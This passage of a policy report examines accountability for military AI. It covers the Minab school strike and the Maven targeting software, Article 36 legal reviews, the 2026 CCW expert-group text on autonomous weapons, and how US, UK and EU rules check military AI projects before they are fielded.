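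The most detailed official finding comes from a UN fact-finding mission, which reported on 17 September 2026. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike. The school had operated since 2016 behind a wall separating it from the compound, and had murals, signs and playgrounds. The mission concluded that the American failure to update the targeting databases and confirm that the building was a military objective "went beyond mere negligence", and that the attack was a war crime. It interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, but it is not a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

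A preliminary American assessment reached similar factual conclusions. A person briefed on it said that the United States was "likely" responsible, had not targeted the school intentionally and may have used outdated intelligence, according to CBS News' *U.N.-backed experts allege U.S. war crimes in Iran*. The US government has not directly accepted responsibility, but the evidence that it used outdated data is strong, because the UN mission, the leaked assessment and separate investigations by CNN and Bloomberg all support this explanation.

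The evidence on Maven is weaker and comes mainly from unnamed officials. Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found that "an over-reliance on artificial intelligence", flawed intelligence and old imagery contributed to the attack (carried by The Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that some staff at US Central Command, which conducted the strike, expected Maven to identify old or conflicting intelligence, but it did not. The article gives no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies".

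Accounts differ over whether the people who approved the strike had a warning. Aydogan (2026) reports in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that, according to CNN's sources, alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform prompted users to re-verify old records, and commanders set the alerts aside to move quickly. In the account of Maven, staff relied on software for a warning that never came. Both accounts could be true if the alerts concerned only the age of a record, while staff expected Maven to detect that another source contradicted it. But commanders who override an alert are more answerable for the harm than staff who never received one.

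The legal dispute is also about knowledge. President Trump has said that "nobody" hit the school on purpose, and the White House dismissed the UN body behind the report. Neither response rebuts the mission's charge of recklessness. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise rejected the idea of "a blameless mistake".

Some records from the design stage could have helped, most of all a list of which databases did and did not feed the targeting software. Zee News reports that in 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site in a digital system that was not connected to the main targeting database. A reviewer who compared the list with the places where analysts kept their notes might have found the missing connection years before the war. A signed statement of who had to check the age of the data would also show whether Central Command's staff misunderstood what they had bought, or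 whether the people who integrated Maven had not assigned the job to anyone.

Palantir later built tools that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag information that could disqualify a target. This does not prove that the earlier version was defective, since people often improve a product after an accident. Minutes from design meetings might show whether anybody proposed such a check before the war and, if so, who turned it down. The same files should show whether an old record merely triggered an alert or kept a target off the strike list until somebody checked it, and whether the software logged the name of anyone who overrode the alert or hold.

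Other failures occurred during use or in the routine updating of intelligence. Analysts updated mobile and higher-threat targets first and left fixed sites like the one in Minab for later. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said the pace left less time for checks. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, though Straight Arrow News reports that it later refilled a few posts. Keeping design records would not have updated the file on the school. If CNN's sources are right, the existing alerts would have been enough had commanders acted on them.

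Minab is therefore a poor example of Sparrow's gap. People decided which files to update, which warnings to ignore and how many targets to strike in a day, and the Pentagon can probably identify many of them. The obstacle to holding them accountable is disclosure of the Pentagon's investigation. By October 2026 officials had described it as all but complete for several months, yet advisers to the defence secretary planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. Those 30 days do not begin while the Pentagon calls the investigation "ongoing", so a fixed date would be better.

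## What does international law require before a weapon is fielded?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that added to the Geneva Conventions' protection of war victims, requires a legal review before a weapon's first use. The inquiry into the Minab strike, by contrast, began after the deaths. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must consider whether there are any circumstances, or only some, in which using it would be lawful.

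Those four words cover most of a weapon's life cycle. A ministry studies a weapon when it considers the idea, develops it when engineers start work, acquires it when it signs a contract, and adopts it when the armed forces take it into service. "New" means new to that state, so a state that buys a neighbour's twenty-year-old missiles has to review them too. But Article 36 sets no timetable. A ministry that asks its lawyers for a single opinion a week before it signs the contract can claim to have complied, although changing the design would by then be expensive. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes the law of war, and its 2006 guide to these reviews advises states to begin at the concept stage.

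### What a reviewer asks, and who sees the answer

A reviewer's main questions are roughly these:

1. Has the state joined a treaty that bans this kind of weapon, such as poison gas or blinding lasers?
2. Would the weapon injure soldiers in ways that serve no military purpose?
3. Can its users direct it at a particular military target and limit its effects, or would it strike soldiers and civilians alike?
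4. Would it do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment?
5. If using it would be lawful only in some places or against some targets, which ones?

The diplomats who drafted Article 36 wanted states to judge a weapon's normal or expected use. They did not expect a reviewer to foresee every misuse, since a soldier can murder a prisoner with a lawful rifle. The description of expected use is therefore very important for AI. Software that reliably distinguishes tanks from tractors in a desert may not do so in a town, and a reviewer who reads only "for use against enemy armour" cannot know which setting to ask about.

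Under Article 36, the state that wants the weapon decides whether it is lawful. The article does not require outside inspection, submission of the results to an international body, or publication. The conference that drafted the protocol considered setting up an international committee on weapons, but the proposal fell short of a two-thirds majority. States also have reason to keep reviews secret, since they list a weapon's failures. As a result, outsiders usually cannot tell whether a review was thorough, hasty or never done.

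More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Russia, China and the United Kingdom, but the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are not. Researchers usually estimate that about twenty states conduct reviews. This is a minimum, because there is no register and a state may review its weapons without telling anyone. The states that conduct reviews include the United States, which is not a party but has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since 1974, three years before the protocol existed.

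Ukraine made the same observation to a UN expert group in September 2026, according to the automatic and unofficial transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Its delegate said that some parties to the protocol have no review procedure, while some non-parties have effective ones. Ukraine considers weapon review an "emerging standard" of international law, which would eventually apply to states outside the protocol. Türkiye rejects that idea and told the group that each state should conduct reviews only as its own obligations require, according to the United Nations transcript for 4 September.

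### One weapon from concept to fielding

Suppose the army puts its vehicle-recognition software into a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area and dives on any vehicle the software classifies as military. The operator sets the area and the time limit but does not approve each attack. This example and its numbers are invented.

At the concept stage, the lawyer can quickly establish that no treaty bans such a munition and that its warhead is an ordinary explosive. It is harder to establish whether a commander can direct it only at military vehicles. The statement of need lists "enemy tanks, rocket launchers and lorries", and the army drops lorries from the list after the lawyer objects to them. A tank is a military target by its nature, but a lorry is one only while an army is using it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*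 (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians.

During design, the lawyer must turn legal questions into requirements that engineers can meet. For example, because the software cannot recognise when a crew is trying to surrender, the lawyer asks for a radio link that lets the operator call off an attack. *Compliance is proved not asserted*, by British barristers at Pump Court Chambers, warns that a project's requirements document rarely includes the legal questions, even though somebody must answer them later. If nobody asks for the radio link during design, the airframe may have no room for it.

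Before the trials, the lawyer tells the testers what evidence the review will need. A count of successful hits on tanks is of little use without a count of the civilian vehicles that the munition flew past. Pump Court Chambers advises teams to decide beforehand who should watch each trial, since a company's report on its own product carries less weight than a demonstration watched by the customer or an independent observer. The barristers also note that a reviewing state does not want "a terabyte of telemetry", so the lawyer needs a summary that links each legal question to a result, with the raw data available for checking.

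The trial report arrives before the army signs the contract. The munition encountered 300 civilian vehicles and attacked none of them, but only ten of these encounters were in snow. The lawyer approves it for use outside towns, for at most twenty minutes at a time, and not in snow. At an event listed by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argued that the procurement stage deserves attention. This is when ministries specify how people and machines will interact, review whether the weapon is lawful and check that it works.

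When the army fields the munition, it copies the lawyer's conditions into the manual and the training course. Engineers can build some conditions, such as the twenty-minute limit, into the software. The review does not make every later attack lawful. A commander who launches the munition next to a crowded road must still take precautions and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage.

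### Judging a weapon by its error rate

The lawyer excluded snow because ten good results prove very little. If the munition attacked 26% of the civilian vehicles it met in snow, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting through ten encounters without a mistake (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). By the same reasoning, 300 encounters without a mistake are good evidence only that the overall error rate is below about 1%. At a 1% error rate, the army's munitions would wrongly attack 20 civilian vehicles if they met 2,000. This calculation assumes that the trial vehicles resembled those in the war zone.

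No treaty sets an acceptable error rate. Lawyers have long approved weapons whose performance is known only statistically, such as artillery. Shells scatter around the aiming point, but a commander can draw a circle around that point and keep it away from a school. A recognition model's mistakes may instead be concentrated on one type of object, so that a munition with a low average error rate attacks nearly every snow-covered bus. An average across all conditions is therefore a poor basis for a legal opinion. The lawyer needs separate results for each kind of place, weather and vehicle, and should prohibit use where there are too few results.

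Delegates disputed whether the law requires predictability. In a joint statement on 2 September, Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security conceded that the law of war contains no separate rule on it. They argued that commanders need it anyway, because nobody can take precautions or judge proportionality without foreseeing an attack's effects. France, Australia and Singapore wanted the text to require "adequately" or "sufficiently" predictable systems. These qualifiers are sensible because no weapon is perfectly predictable, but neither specifies how predictable a system must be.

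If the evidence shows that the munition makes fewer mistakes than human gunners, a government has a good reason to prefer it. That does not excuse an attack in conditions where the commander knew, or should have known, that the software would fail.

### Does targeting software need a review?

The munition is plainly a weapon, but software that only recommends targets is harder to classify. "Means of warfare" usually covers weapons and the equipment used to attack with them, while "method" covers the way armed forces use them. A narrow reading leaves out decision-support software because a person decides and a separate weapon does the damage. Defenders of this reading can point out that weather forecasts and spreadsheets also help to plan attacks, and that lawyers could not review every such tool.

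On the broader reading, software that proposes which building to bomb contributes far more to an attack than a weather forecast does. Klaudia Klonowska argued in the 2020 *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law* for reviewing decision-support systems that influence such choices. The broader reading fits the purpose of Article 36 better. If a ministry could avoid a review by adding an approval button, it would have a reason to add one even where the operator has no time to think.

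A lawyer can also avoid the argument over how to classify the software by reviewing the procedure for using it. If an army replaces analysts who study each target for a day with operators who accept recommendations in under a minute, it has arguably adopted a new method of warfare, regardless of that classification. A review of the procedure would also cover staffing and time limits, which a review of the software alone could miss.

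### When does a changed model need another review?

Article 36 does not mention updates, but the ICRC's guide treats a weapon as new if a modification changes how it works. That test is easy to apply to a larger warhead but not to a retrained model, because retraining can change all of a model's weights and barely affect its behaviour, while a small change to the training images can create a serious new error.

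Some delegations wanted to delete the expert group's paragraph on modified weapons. Spain, Ukraine, Peru and Panama defended it. Others worried that "substantial" was too vague a test for which changes need review, and the United Kingdom proposed "material", which it called the more familiar standard in legal review. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the chair used "material" throughout that day's draft. Under the British wording, a state would review changes with a material impact on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects.

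This standard is reasonable, but a description of an update is not enough to apply it. Suppose engineers retrain the munition's model because the enemy has repainted its tanks. It now recognises more of them, but in a repeat of the trials it also attacks 3 of the 300 civilian vehicles. The change is clearly material, and the army knows this only because it ran the trials again. To follow the standard, a state therefore has to test every update to find out which ones need legal review. A weapon that keeps learning while in use would pose a bigger problem, since it might differ from the reviewed version by its second day of use.

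### Resolution 80/58

UN General Assembly resolution 80/58, adopted in December 2025, affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, including pre-design, design, development, evaluation, testing, deployment, procurement and decommissioning. The resolution covers more than weapons, so the dispute over whether decision-support software counts as a weapon matters less here.

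"Pre-design" is notable because it covers work that a ministry might not yet call the study of a weapon. However, the resolution is not binding, and it affirms only that the law applies to matters it already governs. It does not extend Article 36 to states outside the protocol or require anyone to review a dataset. An overseer could still use the list to ask a ministry which rules it applies at each stage and who checks compliance.

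In a companion resolution that covered only autonomous weapons (80/57), the UN General Assembly called on states to finish the expert group's text "with a view to future negotiations".

### The expert group's text of September 2026

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 it held 30 days of formal meetings on elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. It adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026. All 128 parties joined the consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), but the text is not a treaty.

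The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, described the weapons under discussion as combinations of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. On 4 September the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that a system's capability matters, whatever its designers intended. A munition with an automatic mode would therefore fall under the description even if the army planned to approve every attack. The machine makes the selection if the operator enters only "tanks", but not if the operator picks out a particular column of tanks, which is a "specific group of targets" chosen by a person. The description does not cover software that only recommends targets.

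A few days later, in den Bosch presented the adopted report to a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the elements require control and human judgement, and include measures to reduce risk at various stages of the life cycle. These measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The table shows the measures for design, development and testing that states debated in the final week.

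| Measure | What states would do | What they disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Review a system during its study, development, acquisition or adoption, and exchange experience voluntarily | Whether this applies to states outside Additional Protocol I |
| Review after changes | Review developments or modifications that materially affect targeting functions or anticipated effects | Whether to include the paragraph, and how large a change must be |
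| Testing and evaluation | Assess performance in the expected operating environments, including through simulations | Whether simulations must be "realistic", and whether they are always necessary |
| Predictability and reliability | Make sure that targeting functions are predictable and reliable, and that people can explain and trace the system's behaviour | Whether to add "adequately" or "sufficiently", and whether these terms belong in a legal text |
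| Bias | Reduce the risks from biased data and models, and from excessive trust in the machine | Whether states "must" or "should" do this |
| Training | Give guidance, training and instructions to those who command or operate the system | Which people to name |

The wording of these working drafts kept changing until the last evening, and Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The paragraph numbers also changed. The ICRC's August paper cites a July draft, in which paragraph 36 covers human judgement and control, and paragraphs 38 and 39 cover the life cycle. Legal reviews were in paragraph 39 on 2 September and in paragraph 37 on the last evening, when Türkiye counted that paragraph among those worded as "must". It is therefore safer to match the ICRC's references to the final report by subject.

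The chair removed an earlier paragraph 34 from the draft of 3 September. It covered manufacturing, among other things, and probably affected weapons still in development more directly than any other part. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Australia had been willing to accept the paragraph but wanted any future treaty to explain how it would work and to include exceptions for research into countermeasures.

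None of the measures in the table gives an outsider access to a project. Britain saw the voluntary exchange of practice as the main value of the paragraph on legal reviews, and thought it could build international confidence in each state's standards. Australia has hosted meetings for such exchanges, most recently in Geneva in March 2025, where government experts described their national procedures. Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute proposed that states also keep operational logs and other records so that they could later reconstruct what a system did. The state that owns the weapon would hold these records.

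### Two more years

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the group's work. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The parties agreed on a longer and vaguer mandate. Anews reports that a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status.

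Some delegations objected to "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The new mandate goes further than the old one, under which the group could only formulate elements and had to leave their legal nature open. But the convention works by consensus, so the states that blocked a negotiating mandate in 2026 can also block a treaty in 2028.

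Counts of supporting states vary because they measure different kinds of support. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. In November about 100 states backed binding rules within a short time, according to *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*, a news report reposted by Head Topics. The ICRC counts 163 states that voted for a call for negotiations in October, in a General Assembly committee. A state can vote for such a call without accepting any particular text.

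### Why states disagree about binding rules

Austria wants a treaty because the technology is spreading quickly and each state would otherwise interpret the law for itself. It said in September that "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law, and that more discussion without a negotiating mandate would settle nothing. The ICRC wants rules that go beyond existing law, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The organization finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a serious risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers.

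Russia sees no convincing case for new "preventive" limits. It told the preparatory meeting that existing law covers these weapons, that the weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. Türkiye opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. It also wants to protect legitimate research and industry, and insisted that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data.

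The United States was more positive about the September draft, which it considered a strong enough basis for further talks. It mainly wanted the text to state existing law correctly and clearly mark anything that was not law. In a 2018 working paper, it argued, as Russia does now, that autonomy can reduce civilian harm. Both countries opposed a binding agreement in November, according to Yeni Şafak.

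The claim that existing law is enough is fairly strong for the moment of attack, since the ban on indiscriminate attacks covers every weapon, but much weaker for the years before fielding. Article 36 does not bind the United States, Israel or Türkiye, and no outsider can check whether Russia or any other party complies. A new protocol could set common standards for testing and for reviewing updates, but each state would choose whether to join. States that joined would still judge their own weapons unless the protocol also provided for inspection or reporting.

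## How do states check their own military AI projects?

Even if a new protocol required testing and legal review, each government would probably still do both itself, so much depends on its internal rules. The United States has published some of the most detailed rules. These apply the strictest checks to weapons that select targets by themselves, and leave most targeting software to the ordinary procedure for buying software.

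### Two approvals for an autonomous weapon

The main American rule is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds need testing and a legal review. Unless exempt, an autonomous weapon also needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces field it.

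If an American team wanted to build the loitering munition from the previous section, it would need approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development. There is little hardware to examine yet, so these officials judge the design and the plans. They ask whether commanders and operators will be able to exercise judgement over the use of force. They also ask whether the munition will stop or seek instructions if it cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area, how the team will test it, and what a preliminary legal review found. An official who wants a radio link for calling off attacks can request it while it is still cheap to add.

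Before fielding, the team has to show that all this works. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief for this review, and the officials examine trial results, the operator's display, training and the final legal review. If a later version has substantially different algorithms, targets or operating conditions, the team must go through the review again. The 2023 update also created a working group to support the senior reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

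Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects and not people
- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, under the same two conditions
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

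The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review, though not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. A provision drafted in the U.S. Congress, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, would make the Pentagon report such waivers.

The largest gap in pre-deployment monitoring is at the research stage. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy in 2023, told reporters that the directive does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense. A laboratory can therefore spend years training software to recognise people before anyone has to tell the senior officials. The directive determines who has to approve a weapon but, Horowitz added, does not prohibit any particular one. The Pentagon does not publish a list of the weapons these officials have approved or rejected.

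### An overdue update

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, which would leave the 2023 text in force.

The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon could change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of an agreed definition a critical gap. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes that the definition include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. If the Pentagon agreed, some targeting software might need senior approval for the first time.

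The Pentagon's own planning makes the question more pressing. In April 2026 it approved a new targeting doctrine, which it has not released. The doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports a Pentagon official's reply that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The two statements are compatible because the official was describing current systems, while the passage comes from a chapter on future systems, which are now in research and design.

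The June memorandum also cancelled a 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance, which had required national security agencies to keep inventories of high-impact AI and assess its risks before use. It ordered officials to write a replacement policy, again within 90 days, along with a classified annex. The June memorandum, which Nguyen and Horowitz assess in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, places accountability in the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. This makes the checks inside that chain more important.

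### Software that skips the senior review

If the army's vehicle-recognition software only recommends targets, it would be at most part of a semi-autonomous weapon, so it would not need senior approval under Directive 3000.09. In the United States, the main checks would come from the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's standard procedure for buying software. The pathway has a planning phase, then an execution phase in which the team builds and delivers the software.

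In June 2026, Lugo and Davis examined whether a programme office on that pathway could follow the written rules and end up with adequate controls. Studying real programmes would have taken years and required access to internal files, so they compared Targeting AI, the hypothetical programme described earlier, with another hypothetical programme that uses conventional software to plan fuel-efficient flights. If the rules worked for flight planning but not for targeting, the problem was probably in how the rules dealt with AI.

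They took both programmes through five tasks: obtaining data, planning tests, securing and tracing the software, maintaining it after release, and providing for human oversight. For each task they graded the guidance on a scale of three:

- "explicit" if it contained a direct requirement, an assigned role or a trigger for a decision
- "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to follow consistently
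- "absent" if it offered nothing useful at the point of decision

Targeting AI received a grade of "explicit" only for testing and "partial" for the other four tasks. Even the "explicit" grade depended on supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office, which a team might not know about. The ordinary rules were generally enough for the flight planner.

Human oversight is graded "partial" because the Pentagon has published principles on accountability, limits of use and the ability to switch a system off, but the pathway does not require a plan for human oversight. It also has no fixed check, before a programme enters the execution phase, that people will be able to supervise and override the software. Managers can add both, but they can complete every compulsory document without doing so.

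One analyst did all the grading, because only one of the two researchers had worked in defence acquisition, and nobody tested whether a second person would give the same grades. The line between "partial" and "explicit" is therefore open to argument. The finding that a check is missing is better supported, since anyone can read the instruction and look for it. The study cannot show how often the gap affects real programmes, because it examined only planning documents for hypothetical ones.

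Some of the credit for maintenance may also be too generous. It rests on a White House budget office memorandum that recommends good contract terms for continued testing, independent evaluation and a return to an earlier version if an update goes wrong, but exempts national security systems, which would almost certainly include targeting software.

Lugo and Davis propose a separate route for AI inside the existing pathway. Its required documents would describe the training data, list what should trigger retraining or renewed approval, and include the plans for human oversight. This looks like a modest change, because the Decision Authority already has to approve the move to execution and the Pentagon would mainly have to tell that official what to look for.

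### Britain and the European Union

British rules base scrutiny on a project's risk, whether or not it is a weapon. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a defence ministry directive from November 2024, covers AI across the ministry, including decision-support software. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks from the planning stage onwards and repeat the assessment as the project changes. The riskiest projects need approval from more senior people.

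This approach would catch the vehicle-recognition software that the American senior review misses. Its weakness is that each team makes the first risk rating of its own project, so a team that underestimates the danger may not send the project to the people who would have corrected the mistake. Someone outside the team should therefore recheck a sample of the projects rated low risk.

The European Union checks projects when it decides whether to fund them. The European Defence Fund pays for joint defence research and development, and its 2021 regulation requires the European Commission to screen proposals for ethical problems before signing a grant agreement. Applicants assess their own project first. Independent experts then help examine proposals that raise serious issues, and the Commission can reject a project that does not meet the requirements.

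The regulation also bars the fund from paying to develop lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage people. This is stricter than Directive 3000.09, which bans no weapons. But the exclusion covers only strikes against people, so a weapon that attacks only unoccupied vehicles might qualify for funding. Because the rule requires only the "possibility" of control, a company could also argue that a weapon qualifies if operators can turn on a human approval step, even if armies will usually leave it off. And a government that wants an excluded weapon can pay for it from its own budget.

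The EU's AI Act does not fill this gap because it exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force later uses the same system, the law applies to that use. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public must also still meet its civilian duties, including technical documentation, even if an army is one of its customers. A defence ministry could ask for those documents, though the company wrote them with other uses in mind.

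| Rule | What it covers | When the main check comes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Before formal development and before fielding | Early research, and most software that only recommends targets |
| US Software Acquisition Pathway | Military software | When a programme moves from planning to execution | A fixed check on human oversight |
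| UK JSP 936 | AI throughout the defence ministry | At several stages, depending on risk | Projects whose teams underestimate the risk |
| European Defence Fund | Projects that apply for EU money | Before the grant agreement | Projects with only national funding |
| EU AI Act | Mainly civilian AI | Varies with the type of system | Exclusively military systems |

### What to decide before anyone writes code

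The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) is a toolkit of good practices that researchers at the University of Southern Denmark compiled with 49 specialists in technology, law, politics and military affairs. It gives more guidance on early development than the official rules do. The specialists saw human agency as understanding what a system will do, having time to deliberate, and being able to affect how the system is used. The toolkit marks which of these three parts each practice supports.

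Eleven practices apply before development begins. Political and military leaders should set the system's purpose and limits, including places and targets for which it is unsuitable. They should also decide how much risk they accept and match the amount of human intervention to it. For instance, they could limit the speed of decisions in riskier uses or require a person to cross-check the output. They should choose how the project will record its tests, and consider whether routine use of the system would make people lose skills they need when it fails.

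The toolkit also calls for leaders to settle some basic choices about the operator's screen at this stage, because small design choices can have "domino effects" later. In the invented example of the eight-hour shift, the ministry would have to decide how many alerts one person can handle, and only then would engineers pick a confidence threshold.

During research, the emphasis moves to records and the interface. Developers should document where the training data came from, who selected and labelled it, and which regions or groups it represents badly. They should also ensure that somebody reads this documentation. Future users should help design the interface, which should show when the system is failing and offer several courses of action. In targeting software, the interface could show which data led to a proposed target.

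Many of these practices are familiar from other military equipment, as the project acknowledges. They are sensible, but the toolkit does not rank them or specify how much is enough. The participants based it on their experience rather than on a comparison of projects that did and did not follow the advice. A ministry could claim to follow nearly all of it without changing much. The practices would be more useful as questions with a deadline, such as "Who decided, before the contract, how many alerts an operator can handle?"

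The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain gives similar but more general advice. The commission grew out of the REAIM summits, where governments, companies and researchers discuss military AI. Its September 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, calls on states to build legal and ethical requirements into systems from the start and apply them throughout the life cycle. It also calls for people to keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The report may help ministers agree on aims, but a project manager would still need the kind of detail in the toolkit.

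### When a company controls the model

A ministry that buys a model from a company can demand only the records it is entitled to by contract or law. The company may treat its training data and internal test results as trade secrets. If the model runs on the company's computers, the company may also be able to change or withdraw it. The ministry can test what the model does, but it might not learn which problems the developers already knew about.

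In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use the company's technology. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be allowed any use the Pentagon considered lawful. President Trump then tried to bar federal agencies from using Anthropic's model Claude, and Hegseth moved to classify the company as a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy could use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Maven was using Claude in March 2026, so the government was trying to remove a supplier that its own commanders relied on.

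The June memorandum supports the government's side. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, for example to allow testing.

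The government has good reason to fear losing a system in the middle of an operation. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry, after reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. But a company that refuses in advance to supply a model for one purpose does not create the same danger, because the military can plan around the refusal or find another supplier. Punishing both kinds of conduct would remove one of the few checks on a project that come from outside the chain of command. The Pentagon can reply that nobody elected the company, and that the government should decide lawful military policy. That argument supports letting the government choose its suppliers more strongly than it supports labelling a company a security risk because it asked for limits.

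The rule on modifications should help overseers, because a supplier could no longer replace an approved model without telling anyone. However, the ministry can judge whether a change is material only if it has its own tests and staff to run them. The memorandum does not expressly give agencies a right to see training data or a developer's list of known failures. A ministry that wants these has to ask for them before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

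That is also why the AutoPractices toolkit recommends keeping several suppliers, and why it warns ministries against relying on vendors' claims or on test results from allies. The memorandum also calls for diverse suppliers. But a ministry that replaces one model with another has to test again, because the evidence about the old model does not apply to the new one.

### Who oversees the overseers?

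A project's own testers know it best, but they usually answer to managers who want to finish on time. So in 1983 Congress created an independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to judge whether weapons work under realistic conditions. The director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress.

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He described some of its work as redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. Half the staff cannot follow the same number of programmes as closely, even if some of the office's work did duplicate what the military services already do. AI also adds to the workload, since every material update may need a new trial. Other internal checks changed that year too. President Trump dismissed the inspectors general of the Pentagon and more than a dozen other agencies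 in January, and Hegseth replaced the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February. The new officials may do these jobs well, but knowing that their predecessors were removed may make them less willing to object.

Auditors outside the ministry have more protection. The US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, found in 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI, but it had no power to order the Pentagon to write any. Auditors, like legislators who follow the budget, also tend to get involved late.

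Legislators can demand information and withhold money. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, and to report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These reports do not cover projects still in research or targeting software outside the directive. Few members of Congress have the technical staff to question a test report, and much of the material is secret.

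In Britain, a House of Lords committee called for Parliament to be at the centre of decisions about AI in weapons in its 2023 report *Proceed with Caution*. It also wanted the defence ministry to publish the membership, agendas and minutes of its AI ethics panel and to give the panel a wider role. A ministry can easily ignore a panel that can only advise and whose advice is kept private. France's defence ethics committee has published at least some of its work. In 2021 it advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted research into more limited autonomy, so outsiders can compare later French projects with that advice.

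None of these bodies is enough alone. A testing office can understand a model but may lose staff if it is unpopular, while a parliament is independent but often lacks expertise. They are most useful when one depends on another, for example if testers must send their findings to legislators before the minister can edit them. A public count of reviews, waivers and rejected projects would also help, without revealing how any weapon works. If senior officials had approved every proposal for ten years, legislators would have good reason to ask how thorough the reviews were.

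### When delay costs lives

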